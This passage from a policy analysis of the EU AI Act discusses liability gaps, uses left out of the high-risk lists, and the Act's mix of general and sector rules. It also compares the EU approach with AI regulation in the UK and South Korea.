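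More than 60 civil society organisations asked for bans on uses such as predictive policing and AI in border control. The Commission rejected most of these requests because it expected the high-risk requirements to make such systems sufficiently accurate, transparent and fair. Legislators later banned one form of crime prediction, but most of the other uses remain legal.

A suspect who knows exactly how a system works may be able to avoid it, which is a reason for some secrecy. But a public entry could state that a border authority uses AI to assess asylum applications without revealing how the system works. Asylum seekers often have little money, little time and limited knowledge of the local language, so they need this information at least as much as job applicants do.

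#### Compensation and the withdrawn liability directive

The Act gives people no right to compensation. In 2021 the Commission left this to a separate initiative on liability. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board criticised the first impact assessment for not making clear how the Act and that initiative would interact. In the consultation on the White Paper, 72% of respondents rated clear liability and safety rules as "very important", a larger share than for any other requirement listed, including data quality and human oversight.

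The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of its duties had caused the system's harmful output, which is otherwise very hard for an outsider to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect Parliament and the Council to agree.

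The EU's new Product Liability Directive fills part of this gap. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Somebody injured by a defective surgical robot can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. But the directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, not discrimination alone. A loan applicant rejected by a biased program has to rely on other laws.

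The provider's tests and records under the AI Act may help the applicant indirectly, but the Act gives authorities, not the people affected, access to the technical documentation. Respondents to the expert survey considered a liability law an important addition.

#### Uses and harms outside the lists

Listing high-risk uses makes the Act predictable but leaves gaps. In 2020 the European Parliament wanted to treat AI in taxation as high-risk. The Commission left it out because it considered existing law sufficient and saw too little evidence of harm. A program that helps a tax office choose whom to audit normally falls outside Annex III, although a false suspicion can be as damaging as a refused loan. The Commission also admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was generally scarce, so a lack of evidence was a poor reason to leave out taxation while listing other uses.

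The Commission left the profiling and targeting of voters and consumers largely to platform, data protection and consumer law. This avoids duplication, but the AI Act is therefore comprehensive only in combination with other laws. If one of those laws is weak or badly enforced, the AI Act often provides no fallback.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies laws and guidelines from the EU, India, the United States and China to an example agentic system that classifies chest X-rays, retrieves patient records, drafts referrals and sometimes books the follow-up appointment. It concludes that all the regimes cover the data and the model, but "none reaches the agent" at the stage where it acts.

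That conclusion is too broad for the AI Act. If the booking function is part of a high-risk medical system, the requirements for logging and human oversight apply to the whole system. The criticism better fits a general agent that cancels the wrong insurance policy for its user. That task is not on the high-risk list, so the Act may require little more than telling people they are dealing with AI.

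### A hybrid law

Many arguments for and against the Act treat it as more horizontal than it is. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) notes that, although legislators wrote the Act as a horizontal law, its conformity assessments depend on many sector-specific rules. The Carnegie Endowment similarly says the EU's approach only "leans horizontal". Carnegie considers a purely general law too vague and a collection of unconnected sector laws too hard to comply with.

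China reached a mixture from the other direction, starting with separate regulations for recommendation algorithms and for "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes. But both regulations require companies to enter their algorithms in the same national register, so officials can collect similar information about very different systems.

The AI Act's bans, transparency duties and rules for general-purpose models apply across sectors. Its high-risk rules are less uniform, since they apply directly to recruitment software but to cars only through vehicle law. A supplier to several sectors may therefore have to follow several sets of rules, even though the Act is meant to be one general law.

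The 2026 amendment moved the Act further towards sector rules by transferring machinery to them and allowing the Commission to limit duplicate duties for other products. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes interprets the amendment as a shift in priorities from managing risks and protecting rights towards removing barriers for business. This is plausible for the package as a whole, but a move towards sector rules need not weaken protection if those rules must include equivalent requirements by a deadline, as they must for machinery.

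### The UK and South Korea

The UK chose to rely on existing regulators. Its 2023 white paper, quoted in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, describes a "context-specific" framework that does not assign rules or risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. Regulators were still using this approach in 2026. For example, their joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience deals with advanced AI as part of their work on operational resilience.

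South Korea has a general law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Its category of "high-impact" AI resembles the EU's high-risk class and includes hiring, lending and medical devices. But the law has no list of banned practices, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or less than €20,000. Companies that break the EU's high-risk rules will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The South Korean government announced it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

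The provider of a CV-screening tool would therefore face different rules in the EU, South Korea and the UK. The EU will require it to complete a conformity assessment from December 2027. South Korea already requires it to manage risks and ensure human oversight, among other duties, although the penalties are small. The UK requires no comparable assessment before sale, but equality and data protection law apply when an employer uses the tool. The UK's data protection authority has audited providers of such tools, another example of how much a sectoral system can depend on a regulator that works across sectors.

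South Korea has sector guidance as well as a general AI law. Its financial regulators issued AI guidelines in 2026 under their ordinary supervision of banks and other firms. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), this combination is common. Of the 101 laws, guidelines and other instruments on general-purpose AI that the study examined, 25 dealt with a single sector. These 25 contained 97 of the 382 relevant provisions, or about four each, which is roughly the same average as for the general instruments. All 25 came from ten of the 20 jurisdictions, and the rest had only general instruments.

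These figures show that governments use both methods, but not which one works better. A count of provisions does not measure how well people follow them, and a single binding rule can matter more than ten pages of guidance.

Judging the designs by how much AI investment each country attracts could confuse cause and effect. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* observes that countries leading AI research, such as the United States, the UK and Israel, tend to prefer context-specific rules. They may have chosen lighter rules because they already had a large AI industry to protect. Taxes, energy prices and access to capital also differ between countries and probably influence investment at least as much as the form of an AI law.

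Levels of protection are also hard to compare at present. The EU's main high-risk rules do not apply yet, and South Korea's law has been in force for less than a year. The UK has more experience with its approach, but discrimination by software is hard to detect anywhere, so a low number of known cases could mean either good protection or poor detection. One respondent to the European expert survey said voluntary commitments had failed in the UK because model developers did not provide the early access for testing they had promised. This is a reason to make testing duties binding, but a country could do that in a general law or a separate law on models.

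The EU also risks a patchwork of national laws, because its 27 governments can respond in different ways if it leaves a use of AI unregulated. The UK and South Korea each have one national government, so they can leave a use to a sector regulator without this risk. Even if the British approach proves successful in the UK, it might not prevent the EU's single market from fragmenting.
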